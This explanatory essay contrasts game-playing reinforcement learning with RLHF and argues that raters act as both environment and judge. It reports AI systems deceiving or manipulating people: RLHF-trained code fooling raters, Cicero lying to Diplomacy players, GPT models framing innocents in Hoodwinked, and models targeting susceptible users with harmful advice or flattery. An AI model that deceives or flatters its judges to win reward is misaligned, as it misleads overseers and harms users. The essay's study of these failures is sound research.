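# Humans as Both Environment and Judge in RLHF, Unlike Opponents in Games

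## Agents, environments, rewards and human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems, mostly the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare answers the model has written, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training then pushes the model towards answers the second network scores highly. RLHF is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Some of that field's most famous results came from games.

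In Go, a program's opponent influences what happens next on the board, but the rules determine who wins, so the program can raise its score only by reaching positions that win under those rules. In RLHF, a person, or a model that imitates a person's judgement, is both environment and judge. People write the messages that the language model answers, react to its answers, and determine how much reward each answer earns. The language model can therefore raise its score by answering better, and perhaps also by changing what its judge believes or feels.

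### The reinforcement-learning loop

The agent is the system that acts, and its policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, or state. In modern systems, a neural network computes those probabilities. The environment is everything that responds to the agent's actions and determines the next state, including any opponent or conversation partner. Reward is the number that training is meant to maximize, and the judge is whatever supplies it, which can be a rule, a person or a model of a person. At each step, the agent receives a state and takes an action, the judge returns a reward (often zero), and the environment produces the next state. Training then adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more probable.

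In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that standard reinforcement learning treats the reward as a fixed part of the environment that the agent's designer cannot change. Combining environment and judge in this way does little harm for a board game, but for a chatbot it hides the fact that people play two different roles, as the users it talks to and as the judges of its responses.

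*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that was the first to beat a professional at the full game of Go. The paper shows a position from an informal game against that professional, the European champion Fan Hui. The state was the board, with AlphaGo to play black. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves. The policy network gave each move a probability, a search looked ahead along the promising ones, and AlphaGo placed a stone. Fan Hui answered with a white stone, and the board with both stones on it was the next state. In training, the reward is zero until the game ends, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Fan Hui said afterwards that he preferred the reply AlphaGo's search had predicted to the one he had played, but his opinion did not affect the score.

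*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes the sample prompt "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". When a chatbot answers this prompt, the prompt is the state and the language model is the policy. The model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, though RLHF usually counts the whole response as a single action. No rulebook determines whether the five ideas are good, so a person has to judge them, or a network trained on such judgments has to score them.

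### Imitation first, reward second

Many reinforcement-learning agents start from random behaviour. AlphaGo and RLHF-trained language models do not, which makes them a better pair to compare than most. Silver and colleagues first trained a network to predict the moves of human players, using 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it guessed the human's move 57% of the time on positions it had not seen. They copied its weights into a second network and let that one play against earlier versions of itself, a practice called self-play, adjusting it towards moves that led to wins. The second network beat the first in more than 80% of their games. (The finished program kept both: the imitator proposed moves for the search, and games by the self-play network taught AlphaGo to evaluate positions.)

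InstructGPT, the family of OpenAI models that Ouyang and colleagues trained, followed a similar path. It began as GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next token of internet text. It then learned to imitate demonstrations written by contractors, on about 13,000 training prompts, before reinforcement learning began. In both projects the developers wanted something that imitation does not directly optimize. In Go this was winning, which they could count, while for InstructGPT it was following instructions helpfully, which they again measured mainly by human preference. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

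### From comparisons to a reward model

RLHF starts by sampling two or more responses to the same prompt from the current model. A person, called a rater, says which is better, and that judgment becomes training data. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. As Lambert points out, the winner of a comparison is only better than the alternatives shown. The comparison is used for training even if both responses are wrong.

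The next step is to turn these verdicts into a score for any response, including ones that no rater has seen. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace to a 1952 paper. It supposes that every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as exp(r) allows the score r to be any number, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) then gives

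P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%.

The reward model is a network, usually a language model with its output layer replaced, that reads a prompt and a response and returns r. Training minimizes

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

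averaged over all the comparisons. If the reward model puts A ahead by 1 and the rater did choose A, the loss is about 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is about 1.31, and the correction to the network is correspondingly larger.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. In Go, a reward of +1 means a won game, but a reward-model score of 1.3 means nothing until it is compared with another response's score. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, and shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

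### Maximizing the learned reward

Once the reward model exists, the raters can go home. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the reward model as a surrogate for human feedback during training. The policy writes responses to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to

maximize E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

In this formula:

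- x is a prompt drawn from a dataset, and y is the response that the policy writes to it.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to that response.
- π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model, the one that had only imitated, gave to the same response.
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score.
- β is a positive number that the developers choose. It sets the price of drifting away from the starting model.
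- E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses.

The second term is the drift penalty. If training has made a response ten times as probable as it was initially, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of ten, or about 2.3β. Averaged over responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The policy that maximizes the objective exactly gives each response its starting probability multiplied by exp(r(x, y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A large β keeps the policy close to where it began, and a small β lets it move further to raise the score. Ouyang and colleagues also tried adding a term that rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well, because plain RLHF had made the model worse at some standard language tests.

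The penalty in RLHF is meant to limit over-optimization of the reward model, which means raising the score past the point where it still tracks what raters like. The update rule that Silver and colleagues published for AlphaGo has no such term. Instead, they drew opponents at random from a pool of earlier versions of the policy so that it would not overfit to a single one. Both safeguards are meant to keep the policy from learning tricks that work only on one opponent in Go or only on the judge in RLHF.

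Ouyang and colleagues adapted this three-stage recipe from earlier work on summarizing text and continuing it in a given style, and it was the standard method around the time ChatGPT came out. Lambert reports that by 2026 leading models instead go through many rounds of training, which combine RLHF with other methods. One of these is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to, say, a mathematics problem. The last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose training is unusually well documented, used both checkable problems and reward models for general preferences. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people and how much from other AI systems.

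### Three rewards for one answer

The word "reward" covers several quantities, and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives each its own symbol. The true reward is what the developers want. The human rating is what a rater with limited time and knowledge reports. The training reward is what the policy is optimized on, normally the output of a reward model.

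One of their experiments makes the differences easy to see, because a computer can calculate the true reward. The model had to write a Python program to solve a problem, and each problem came with an average of 34 tests. Raters had ten minutes per program, could run their own tests, and reported their confidence that the program was correct on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers built a substitute. It gave full marks to any program that passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had tried an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

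A program might work for small numbers but fail for large ones, and a rater who tries a few small numbers might see the right output yet remain slightly uneasy.

| Kind of reward | How the experiment sets it | Score for this program |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 if the program passes every test, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Human rating | The rater's confidence after at most ten minutes | 0.75 |
| Training reward | 1 if the program passes the two simplest tests, otherwise 0 | 1 |

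In their analysis, Wen and colleagues counted any confidence above 50% as approval, so this rater's judgment would count as 1. The judgment of a more suspicious rater who settled on 25% would count as 0, which matches the truth, and only the training reward would be wrong.

The substitute imitated the raters fairly well. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters. Actual correctness correlated with human ratings at only 0.49. A policy trained on this signal learns to satisfy the checks people tend to make, which only partly overlap with the checks needed to establish correctness.

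Ordinary reward models also predict their raters' preferences imperfectly. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, put the models' accuracy on unseen comparisons at 60 to 75% at best. Disagreement among people probably explains some of the error, since InstructGPT's reward models matched the choices of the raters who had trained them 72.4% of the time, and those raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reinforcement learning also assumes that the same action in the same state always earns the same reward. This holds in Go, but human preferences, as Lambert, Gilbert and Zick observe, drift over time, possibly even while a rater works through a long batch of examples. A trained reward model does give the same answer every time, but only because it keeps using the preferences its raters had when they labelled the data.

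### One turn and many turns

In InstructGPT's training, an episode is a single exchange. The environment presents a random customer prompt, the policy responds, the reward model returns a score, and the episode ends. Researchers call this a contextual bandit, after the slot machine, because each response gets one score, just as each pull gets one payout. The prompt is the context. Lambert and Calandra even say that RLHF lacks an environment in the canonical sense. In this one-turn training, a response can affect only its own score, because the next prompt comes from the dataset whatever the policy writes, and the customer who wrote the original prompt never sees the response. A game of Go, by comparison, runs to about 150 moves, and each position depends on the moves before it.

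A conversation carries on. The person who asked for five career ideas may reply that she cannot afford time off, or that the third idea has cheered her up, and her message is the next state that the policy faces. In the mathematics of reinforcement learning, a transition function p(next state | state, action) describes how the environment responds. One-turn RLHF has no use for that function. In multi-turn training it describes a human being, or a simulation of one, and the objective becomes the reward summed over the whole exchange:

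maximize E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + r(s₃, a₃) + … ]

where s is the conversation so far at each turn and a is the response. An early response can now pay off later, through its effect on what she writes next and on her mood when the rating comes.

Much training on conversations falls between these cases. A rater may chat with the model and choose between two responses at every turn, and the conversation continues from the one she chose. Developers then commonly split the transcript into separate prompts and treat the earlier turns as fixed text. The policy learns how to respond in the middle of a conversation, but its reward doesn't depend on how the conversation goes afterwards. The rater's reactions can still influence the policy more slowly, because they are part of the transcript on which she bases her later choices, and those choices help train the reward model for the next version.

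## Opponents in games choose moves but do not set the score

Fan Hui's opinion of AlphaGo's play could affect the result only by changing his moves. The same is true of any opponent in a game where the rules alone set the score.

Suppose that the agent takes action a in state s and the opponent replies with move o. Let m stand for everything in the opponent's mind, including what he believes about the agent and how much he likes it. The agent's expected reward is then

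Q(s, a) = Σ P(o | s, a, m) · V(s, a, o)

where the sum runs over the opponent's possible replies and V is the average final result from the position that follows. The opponent's mind affects the probabilities of his replies. It affects V too, but only because V depends on the moves he will make later. Two opponents who would play the same moves to the end of the game are worth exactly the same to the agent, even if one admires it and the other thinks it is cheating. When a person supplies the reward, m also enters the reward directly. A change in her opinion can then pay even if she does nothing else differently, which gives the policy an influence incentive, a reason to work on the judge instead of the task.

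A game-playing program can also learn what a position is worth without anyone's opinion. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi only by playing itself, trained a network to estimate its expected score in any position and used the results of its games to correct the estimates. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) found in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that early in training the chess estimates depended mainly on material, meaning which pieces each side had left, and that king safety and mobility became important only later. Human chess players evaluate positions in similar ways, but AlphaZero learned to do so from wins and losses.

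### Bluffs and feints

Players can see the whole board in chess and Go but not everything in poker or the video game StarCraft II, so an agent has more to gain there from giving its opponents false beliefs. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) collects examples of AI systems that systematically produce false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. One is Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University. In a game against five professionals, it made a large bet without the best cards, and the other players folded.

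A small calculation shows what a bluff is worth. Say the pot holds 100 chips and the agent bets 100 more with a hand that will lose if its one remaining opponent calls. If he folds with probability f, the expected profit is

100f − 100(1 − f) = 200f − 100

so the bluff pays if he folds more than half the time. An opponent who firmly believes that the agent has a strong hand but calls anyway, out of curiosity, costs it 100 chips. One who suspects a bluff and folds because he is tired gives it the pot. A failed bluff can still pay later, because opponents who remember it may call when the agent really does have good cards, but that benefit also comes through what they do.

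The same goes for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, which defeated 99.8% of active human players. Park and colleagues describe how it learned to distract opponents by sending forces to an area it was not going to attack. If an opponent believes the attack is coming but doesn't move his army, AlphaStar gains nothing.

Pleasing an opponent therefore does not in itself raise an agent's score. Games played in language test this contrast with chatbots better than Go does, because an agent can flatter, lie and persuade in them as freely as a chatbot can. AlphaGo could only make moves on a board, so it might differ from chatbots here simply because it could not talk.

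### Haggling for points

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained programs to negotiate in English. Two players see the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and have to divide them. Each player has a private list of what the items are worth. The full set is worth 10 points to each player, but the researchers chose the values so that the players could never both get 10. The players exchange messages until one signals a deal, and then each separately reports who gets what. If the reports conflict, both players score zero. They may also give up after ten turns, in which case both score zero.

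The researchers collected 5,808 dialogues between people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and trained a network to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning to increase the points it earned in negotiations. Lewis and colleagues call this stage self-play, but the partner was a frozen copy of the imitation model, because when both networks learned, their messages drifted away from human language. The strongest version of the agent also planned ahead. It drafted ten possible messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the message that led to the most points on average.

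This agent learned to feign interest in things it did not want. In one dialogue, the two hats were worth 5 points each to it, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing. It first offered the ball in exchange for everything else. Its human partner refused, claiming that the ball was worth no points to them, though it was worth 2. The agent then said that it needed the hats and would give up the rest, and the human accepted. The agent scored 10 and the human 6. Lewis and colleagues report numerous cases like this but no rate, so it isn't clear how much of the agent's success came from the trick. The pretence could help only if the partner agreed to a division that gave the agent more points, so it would have gained the agent nothing if the human had believed it but still held out for a hat.

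But people's feelings did matter. The table gives average points, counting failed negotiations as zero, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Agent | Against the imitation model | Against people |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5, deals in 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8, deals in 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning and planning | 8.3 to 4.2, deals in 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2, deals in 57.2% |

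Against people, the trained agent outscored its partners but earned no more than the plain imitator had. It bargained harder, and people often took zero points rather than give in. It also tended to keep rephrasing the same demand, which worked better on the frozen partner than on humans. An annoyed negotiator can't deduct points for rudeness and can punish the agent only by walking away, which the rules allow but which loses her points too.

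### Cicero's victories

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power. They negotiate in private and then submit orders for their armies and fleets. Players try to capture supply centers, which are particular regions of the map, and a player who holds 18 of the 34 wins outright. Promises are not binding, and players are not scored on what the others think of them.

Cicero, a program that Meta presented in 2022, combines a language model with a separate system for choosing moves. Meta tried to make it honest, partly by training it on a "truthful" subset of human games and partly by training it to write messages that matched the moves it expected to make. Park and colleagues found deceptions in its transcripts that Meta had not reported. Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would help if anyone invaded there.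 Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they could attack. It also agreed to a demilitarized zone with England and soon afterwards proposed a joint attack on England to Germany. When another player asked where Cicero had been after its servers were down for ten minutes, it answered that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

These cases show that Cicero could deceive people, but not how often it did so or what it gained. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to measure both. They first had Cicero play 180 games against copies of itself, in which only three of the seven copies could send messages. Depending on the game, those three could use ordinary English, send only messages about game actions, or send random messages taken from old games. Copies that sent messages about game actions did best, but they gained only 0.2 more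 supply centers than those that sent random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Language seems to have contributed very little, but the copies adopted one another's suggestions in only 7.0% of attempts, so messages may help more against people.

Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games in which people played against several copies of Cicero. Cicero won 20 of them, compared with about 14 expected if all players were equally skilled, since it held 99 of the 168 seats. It also finished with more supply centers on average than people playing the same power. Cicero won mostly because it chose better moves, and it was less persuasive than the humans. The researchers recorded each player's planned orders before negotiations began, then checked whether the player switched to a move that someone had suggested. Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of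 its attempts to persuade humans, compared with 21.1% for humans trying to persuade one another.

Players judged 14.4% of Cicero's messages to be lies, about twice the rate for messages from other humans. By the researchers' automatic count, Cicero broke its commitments less often than people did, but only about half of the cases it flagged were real violations. If the players' trust had been part of the reward, as a rater's trust can be, their suspicion would have lowered Cicero's score even if no one acted on it. In Diplomacy, suspicion could lower the score only by changing the orders other players gave, and Cicero still won most of the games.

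### Opponents attack, and in self-play they improve

An opponent tries to beat the agent. If AlphaGo leaves a group of stones weakly defended, a good opponent attacks it, and AlphaGo learns from the loss to defend better. A rater who compares two chatbot answers is not trying to beat either one. She may look carefully for mistakes, but if she misses a false claim, nobody exploits it, and the answer can still win. Debate between models, a proposed training method, would give each answer an opponent with a reason to expose its mistakes. Companies do hire people to attack their models, but that is a separate job from ordinary rating.

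In self-play, the opponent improves along with the agent. If AlphaZero discovers a trap that its current self falls into, the trap wins games for a while, but the losing side soon learns to avoid it. In a zero-sum game, two equal copies average a reward of zero however strong they become, so the agent can't raise its average score by finding an opponent that keeps falling for the same trap.

In RLHF, the average score is supposed to rise, and the reward model does not learn from the policy's tricks. If it overrates an answer, it keeps overrating it throughout training. Developers can collect new comparisons and train a new reward model, which may correct some of these errors. But the next group of raters may be no harder to fool than the last, whereas the next opponent in self-play has trained on the agent's latest tricks.

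Self-play has limits of its own. *GameSmith* (2026), a paper on training language models through self-play on invented games, describes one in Tic-Tac-Toe. Once both sides play well enough, every game is a draw and both receive zero, so the reward gives them nothing to learn from. An opponent that is a copy of the agent may also share its blind spots. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned through self-play, could still lose to programs trained specifically to beat it. The Deal or No Deal agent, with its frozen partner, had even less protection against such weaknesses, which is probably why it kept repeating demands that real people would not tolerate.

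### Crowdworkers who play and crowdworkers who rate

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, imagines a version of AlphaZero that learns entirely from games against paid crowdworkers, from beginners to experts, with no self-play. Their play would shape the program, but Byrnes thinks it would be misleading to say they had trained it. The program would learn to exploit the weaknesses in their play rather than to imitate them or do what they wanted, and it might use odd strategies that none of them would have thought of.

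Suppose the crowdworkers wanted the program to play cautiously. In RLHF, they would prefer the more cautious of two responses. In Byrnes's version of Go, they would have to wait for a cautious move and then lose on purpose. That would not work if the program was already certain to win, since their bad play could hardly raise its chances. They would also struggle to reward a fairly cautious move a little less than a very cautious one, or to reward a style that shows only over many moves.

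If the crowdworkers instead rated the program after each game, and those ratings replaced the result as its reward, they could encourage cautious play by rating it highly. But if beginners gave high marks after narrow victories, the program might learn to let them win. It would then be exploiting their judgment to get a good rating for a lost game, whereas in Byrnes's original version it exploits their play and actually wins the game when a worker falls for a trap. Because the ratings determine the reward, they give people more control over what the program learns, but they also allow it to gain reward by influencing people's opinions.

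A Go strategy that exploits crowdworkers' mistakes may fail against a professional, which would disappoint a developer who wanted a strong player. Its wins against the crowdworkers would still be real under the rules, and stronger opponents would expose its weakness.

### When players help settle the result

Some games let players decide the result directly, most commonly by resigning when they believe they have lost. *SAI* (2019), a paper on a Go program of that name, reports that self-play games usually end this way in both SAI and Leela Zero, an open-source program built on the method of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. A player resigns when its own estimate of its chances of winning falls below a threshold, so that estimate determines the reward even when it is wrong. If the network wrongly estimates that Black is losing, Black resigns games it could have won, and those results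 then seem to confirm the error.

To check AlphaGo Zero's judgment about when to resign, DeepMind switched resignation off in a share of the self-play training games, so the program played to the end even when it rated its own position as lost. The final result under the rules could then show that the estimate was wrong. A human opponent also has a reason not to resign without cause, because resigning loses the game. A rater loses nothing by giving a bad answer a high score, and often no one can check her score against an actual outcome.

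Go players also have to agree on which stones are dead, because they normally stop before capturing every hopeless stone and remove the dead ones together before counting. Under most rules, players who disagree can resume play and settle the matter on the board, so neither has to accept the other's judgement. Computer Go usually skips this agreement and scores whatever is on the board when both sides pass. In one of the attacks in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo passed too early and lost on this automatic count, although human players would probably have removed some of its opponent's stones and given KataGo the win. The opponent could not change how the board was scored, but it exploited a difference between the scoring rule and ordinary human judgement by leading KataGo into a bad pass.

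In Diplomacy, the surviving players may agree to end the game and share a draw. An agent in a losing position could therefore improve its result by talking, without capturing another supply center. This brings the game closer to RLHF, because the other players' goodwill might affect whether they agree. But each player who agrees gives up a chance to win, and the rules fix what a draw is worth and don't let players vote the agent a victory because they like it.

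Votes matter more in social deduction games such as Werewolf and Hoodwinked. In Hoodwinked, one player secretly kills the others, and after each death the group discusses who did it and votes to banish someone. Park and colleagues describe experiments in which OpenAI's GPT models, playing the killer, invented alibis and blamed innocent players. More advanced models usually did better, partly because they were better at persuading the others not to banish them. The killer's success depends almost entirely on what the voters believe, so these games create much of the same incentive to influence people as RLHF. But the voters are still opponents who lose if the killer fools them, and their votes can be wrong because who the killer is doesn't depend on the vote.

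In the party game Apples to Apples, one of the players does set the score. Each round, the other players put down cards to match a given word, and the judge picks the card she likes best. Her choice can't be a mistake, because the rules award the point to whatever she picks. The game therefore doesn't differ from RLHF in this respect. A player who knows that the judge loves absurd answers will play one even if another card fits the word better.

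## Who talks to the model and who rates it

The judge in Apples to Apples sits at the table, where the other players can learn her taste. A chatbot's judge may be the user, another model, or a contractor who never talks to the chatbot. The choice affects how much the policy can learn about its judge and what it can change in the judge. It also affects when the verdict comes, and whether winning the judge over can help the policy within the same conversation or only after another round of training.

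### Contractors who read finished answers

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Labelers received large batches of posts with two summaries each and picked the better summary. The people who wrote the posts took no part. An earlier project had collected judgments while the model was training, and its labelers rewarded something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. Stiennon and colleagues therefore alternated between collecting a batch and retraining, and they coached their labelers closely. The labelers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

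InstructGPT's developers did much the same, using customers' prompts instead of Reddit posts. Contractors had to work out what the customer wanted from the prompt alone, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors could guess wrong. A prompt may reveal a good deal about the customer but nothing about the contractor who will rate the response. A contractor judging on the customer's behalf may still reward an answer for agreeing with the customer if she thinks he wanted agreement.

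The policy can therefore learn only what raters tend to like, and it learns this through the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues split their contract labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the new group's choices 69.6% of the time, only about three percentage points below their accuracy on the labelers in their training data, so they had mostly learned preferences that the labelers shared.

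An answer can change such a rater's opinion of it as she reads, but it can't affect her mood over a long exchange or what she asks next. She rates the answer after it is finished, and her rating affects the policy only after the developers have trained a reward model on it. Any influence the policy has on her operates across training rounds.

### Crowdworkers who chat and choose

In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the same crowdworkers talked to the language model and rated its replies. They could ask for help with any text-only task. At every turn, the worker chose the more helpful and honest of two replies, and a typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

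In author-coupled labelling, the person who writes the prompt also rates the responses. Lambert points out a practical reason for this arrangement, which is that the conversation can't continue until someone has picked a reply, so a separate rater would have to follow along in real time. It is an open question whether the coupling encourages sycophancy, where the model tells people what they want to hear.

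A worker's messages can give the policy information about her writing ability, beliefs and patience. At one stage, roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data, so the reward model may also have learned some of their personal tastes. Anthropic chose its regular workers for the quality of their conversations, not for their agreement with researchers' judgments, and the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time. Workers were told in their instructions that lying isn't helpful, but they often preferred replies with broken web links.

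A reply can also change the worker's mood, her trust in the model and her next question before she gives her next verdict. But the policy does not learn while she chats. For about five weeks, Anthropic trained new reward models and policies roughly once a week and had the workers chat with the new policies, so an effect on a worker could reach the policy in a later week's training. When a test showed smaller gaps between models than an earlier test had, Bai and colleagues suggested that workers might have come to expect more after using better models, though they attributed the difference mainly to a change in how the models generated text.

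Some workers used nearly the same interface to attack the model. They tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful reply in each pair. They looked for weaknesses as an opponent in a game would, but they also judged the replies, which an opponent doesn't do.

The public website Chatbot Arena also combines the two roles. A visitor writes a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and may continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so visitors cannot judge a model by its reputation. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported a total of more than 3 million votes. These votes produce a public ranking rather than a training reward, but a developer who uses the ranking to choose which version to release is still selecting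 for whatever wins votes.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters. This is some evidence that judging answers to their own prompts does not badly distort people's verdicts. But good overall agreement could still hide problems with the minority of prompts where the visitor has a belief to defend.

### Users' reactions as reward

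Meta has trained a model on the reactions of ordinary users. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can leave a heart, called a Love Reaction, on any message. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a response would receive a heart, given up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. They then trained versions of Meta's Llama model with rewards weighted 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and either 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts.

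In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the largest weight raised the number of hearts by 28%, from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. The model's helpfulness score fell by 16%. Its tone became more cheerful and it said goodbye more often, with the share of responses containing "bye" rising from 0.72% to 2.8%. Some responses to a greeting thanked the user for a nice chat and wished them a wonderful day. People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one.

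A user's earlier messages can give the policy information about her needs and feelings. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, where a chatbot may also affect a user's decisions, her attachment to it and whether she comes back. Meta's method did not directly reward the policy for these effects, because the reward model scored single responses to prompts from past conversations, and the users were no longer there to react. The effects could influence the policy's reward only if Meta collected new reactions and trained again.

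Many other products collect preferences from their users. According to Lambert, ChatGPT has shown people two answers to choose between, and the image generator Midjourney trains on which of several pictures they select. He also calls preference data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a click trained a model or only helped to evaluate it. OpenAI did disclose that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train an update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew in 2025 because the update had made the model too flattering.

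### Models as users and raters

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, replaced both the user and the rater with language models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, rated three of their four types of conversation, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated the fourth. In conversations of more than one turn, the Llama model also wrote the user's later messages. The policy in the main experiments started out as the same Llama model, so in those three types of conversation it was rated by the model it was trained from.

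The policy can learn whatever the simulated user's background and messages reveal. It can also change the transcript that the simulator reads before responding, though not the simulator's weights. In one type of conversation, the simulated user asks whether to try something harmful, decides after reading the advice, and may rate later messages more highly if it tried the thing and enjoyed it. The policy can therefore be rewarded for influencing the user within a single conversation. The simulated user also responds to each new version of the policy during training. To get this kind of feedback from real people, a company would have to deploy its model, collect feedback and retrain it repeatedly.

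A model can also take just one of the roles. The agent in Deal or No Deal talked to a model while the rules set the score. Developers who use AI feedback often have a model compare finished answers, much as a contractor would. Such a rater has no mood for the policy to improve, but any weakness it has affects every answer it rates.

| Arrangement | What the policy can learn about the judge | What it can change in the judge | When the verdict comes | Where influence acts |
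|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate raters (OpenAI's summaries, InstructGPT) | What raters like on average | Her opinion of the answer she is reading | After the answer is finished | Only across training rounds |
| Raters who chat (Anthropic's crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena) | Her views, mood and writing, from her messages | Also her trust, expectations and next question | At every turn, or when an Arena visitor votes | On her within the conversation, on the policy in a later round |
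| Users (Meta's Love Reactions) | Her needs and feelings, from the conversation so far | Also her decisions, attachment and return visits | Whenever she likes, and usually never | On her within the conversation, on the policy in a later round |
| Models | What the simulated user's background and messages reveal | The transcript it reads, but not its weights | During training | Within the conversation if the model also plays the user |

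### Known and unknown judges

Williams and colleagues argue that user feedback is easier to exploit than feedback from paid annotators, because the model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it and can use only tricks that work on annotators on average. Users reveal information about themselves as they talk, so the model can tailor its tricks to each one. Williams and colleagues count Anthropic's crowdworkers as the main exception among annotators, since these workers chatted with the model they were rating.

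A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Say a plain answer scores 6 with every rater, while a flattering one scores 10 with 2% of raters and 4 with the rest. If the policy cannot tell them apart, flattery earns an average of

0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 4 = 4.12

and the plain answer is better. If it can tell them apart, it can flatter the 2% and give everyone else the plain answer, for an average of

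0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 6 = 6.08

More generally, if P(k) is the share of raters of type k and r(y, k) is the score such a rater gives to answer y, then

max over y of Σ P(k) · r(y, k) ≤ Σ P(k) · (max over y of r(y, k))

The left side is the most the policy can earn with one answer when the judge is unknown, and the right side is the most it can earn by choosing a separate answer for each type. The right side is larger unless one answer is best for every type. In the example, the gain over plain answers is only 0.08, but training can still find it. Williams and colleagues report that their models learned to single out susceptible users even when only 2% of users were susceptible.

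In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers to everyday prompts. In every country, people differed widely in whether they preferred answers that reflected traditional or secular values. Someone struggling with a loss, for example, may want an answer that affirms her faith or one that leaves religion out. A policy with no information about its rater has to pick one or offer something in between. If she has mentioned her church, the choice is easy, and giving her the religious answer may simply be good service. But a policy could use the same kind of information to identify a gullible user and give her harmful advice that she will rate highly.

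A policy can mislead raters without information about who they are, because most raters share some weaknesses. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, for example, a program that passed only simple tests could mislead many raters.

### The frozen reward model

During reinforcement learning, the raters are gone and the reward model is fixed, so the policy has nobody to tire out or charm. This stage of RLHF may therefore seem much like Go, where a fixed rule scores the result and the idea of influencing the judge doesn't apply.

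During optimization, the reward model scores the policy's answers and no person has to be persuaded, but the reward model learned its scores from people. If confident answers persuaded raters who had not checked them, the reward model will have learned to score confidence highly. A policy that maximizes this score learns to write answers that would have persuaded those raters, and the same answers may then persuade users. The scoring rule in Go was not learned from people's judgments, so a position can count as a win without convincing anyone.

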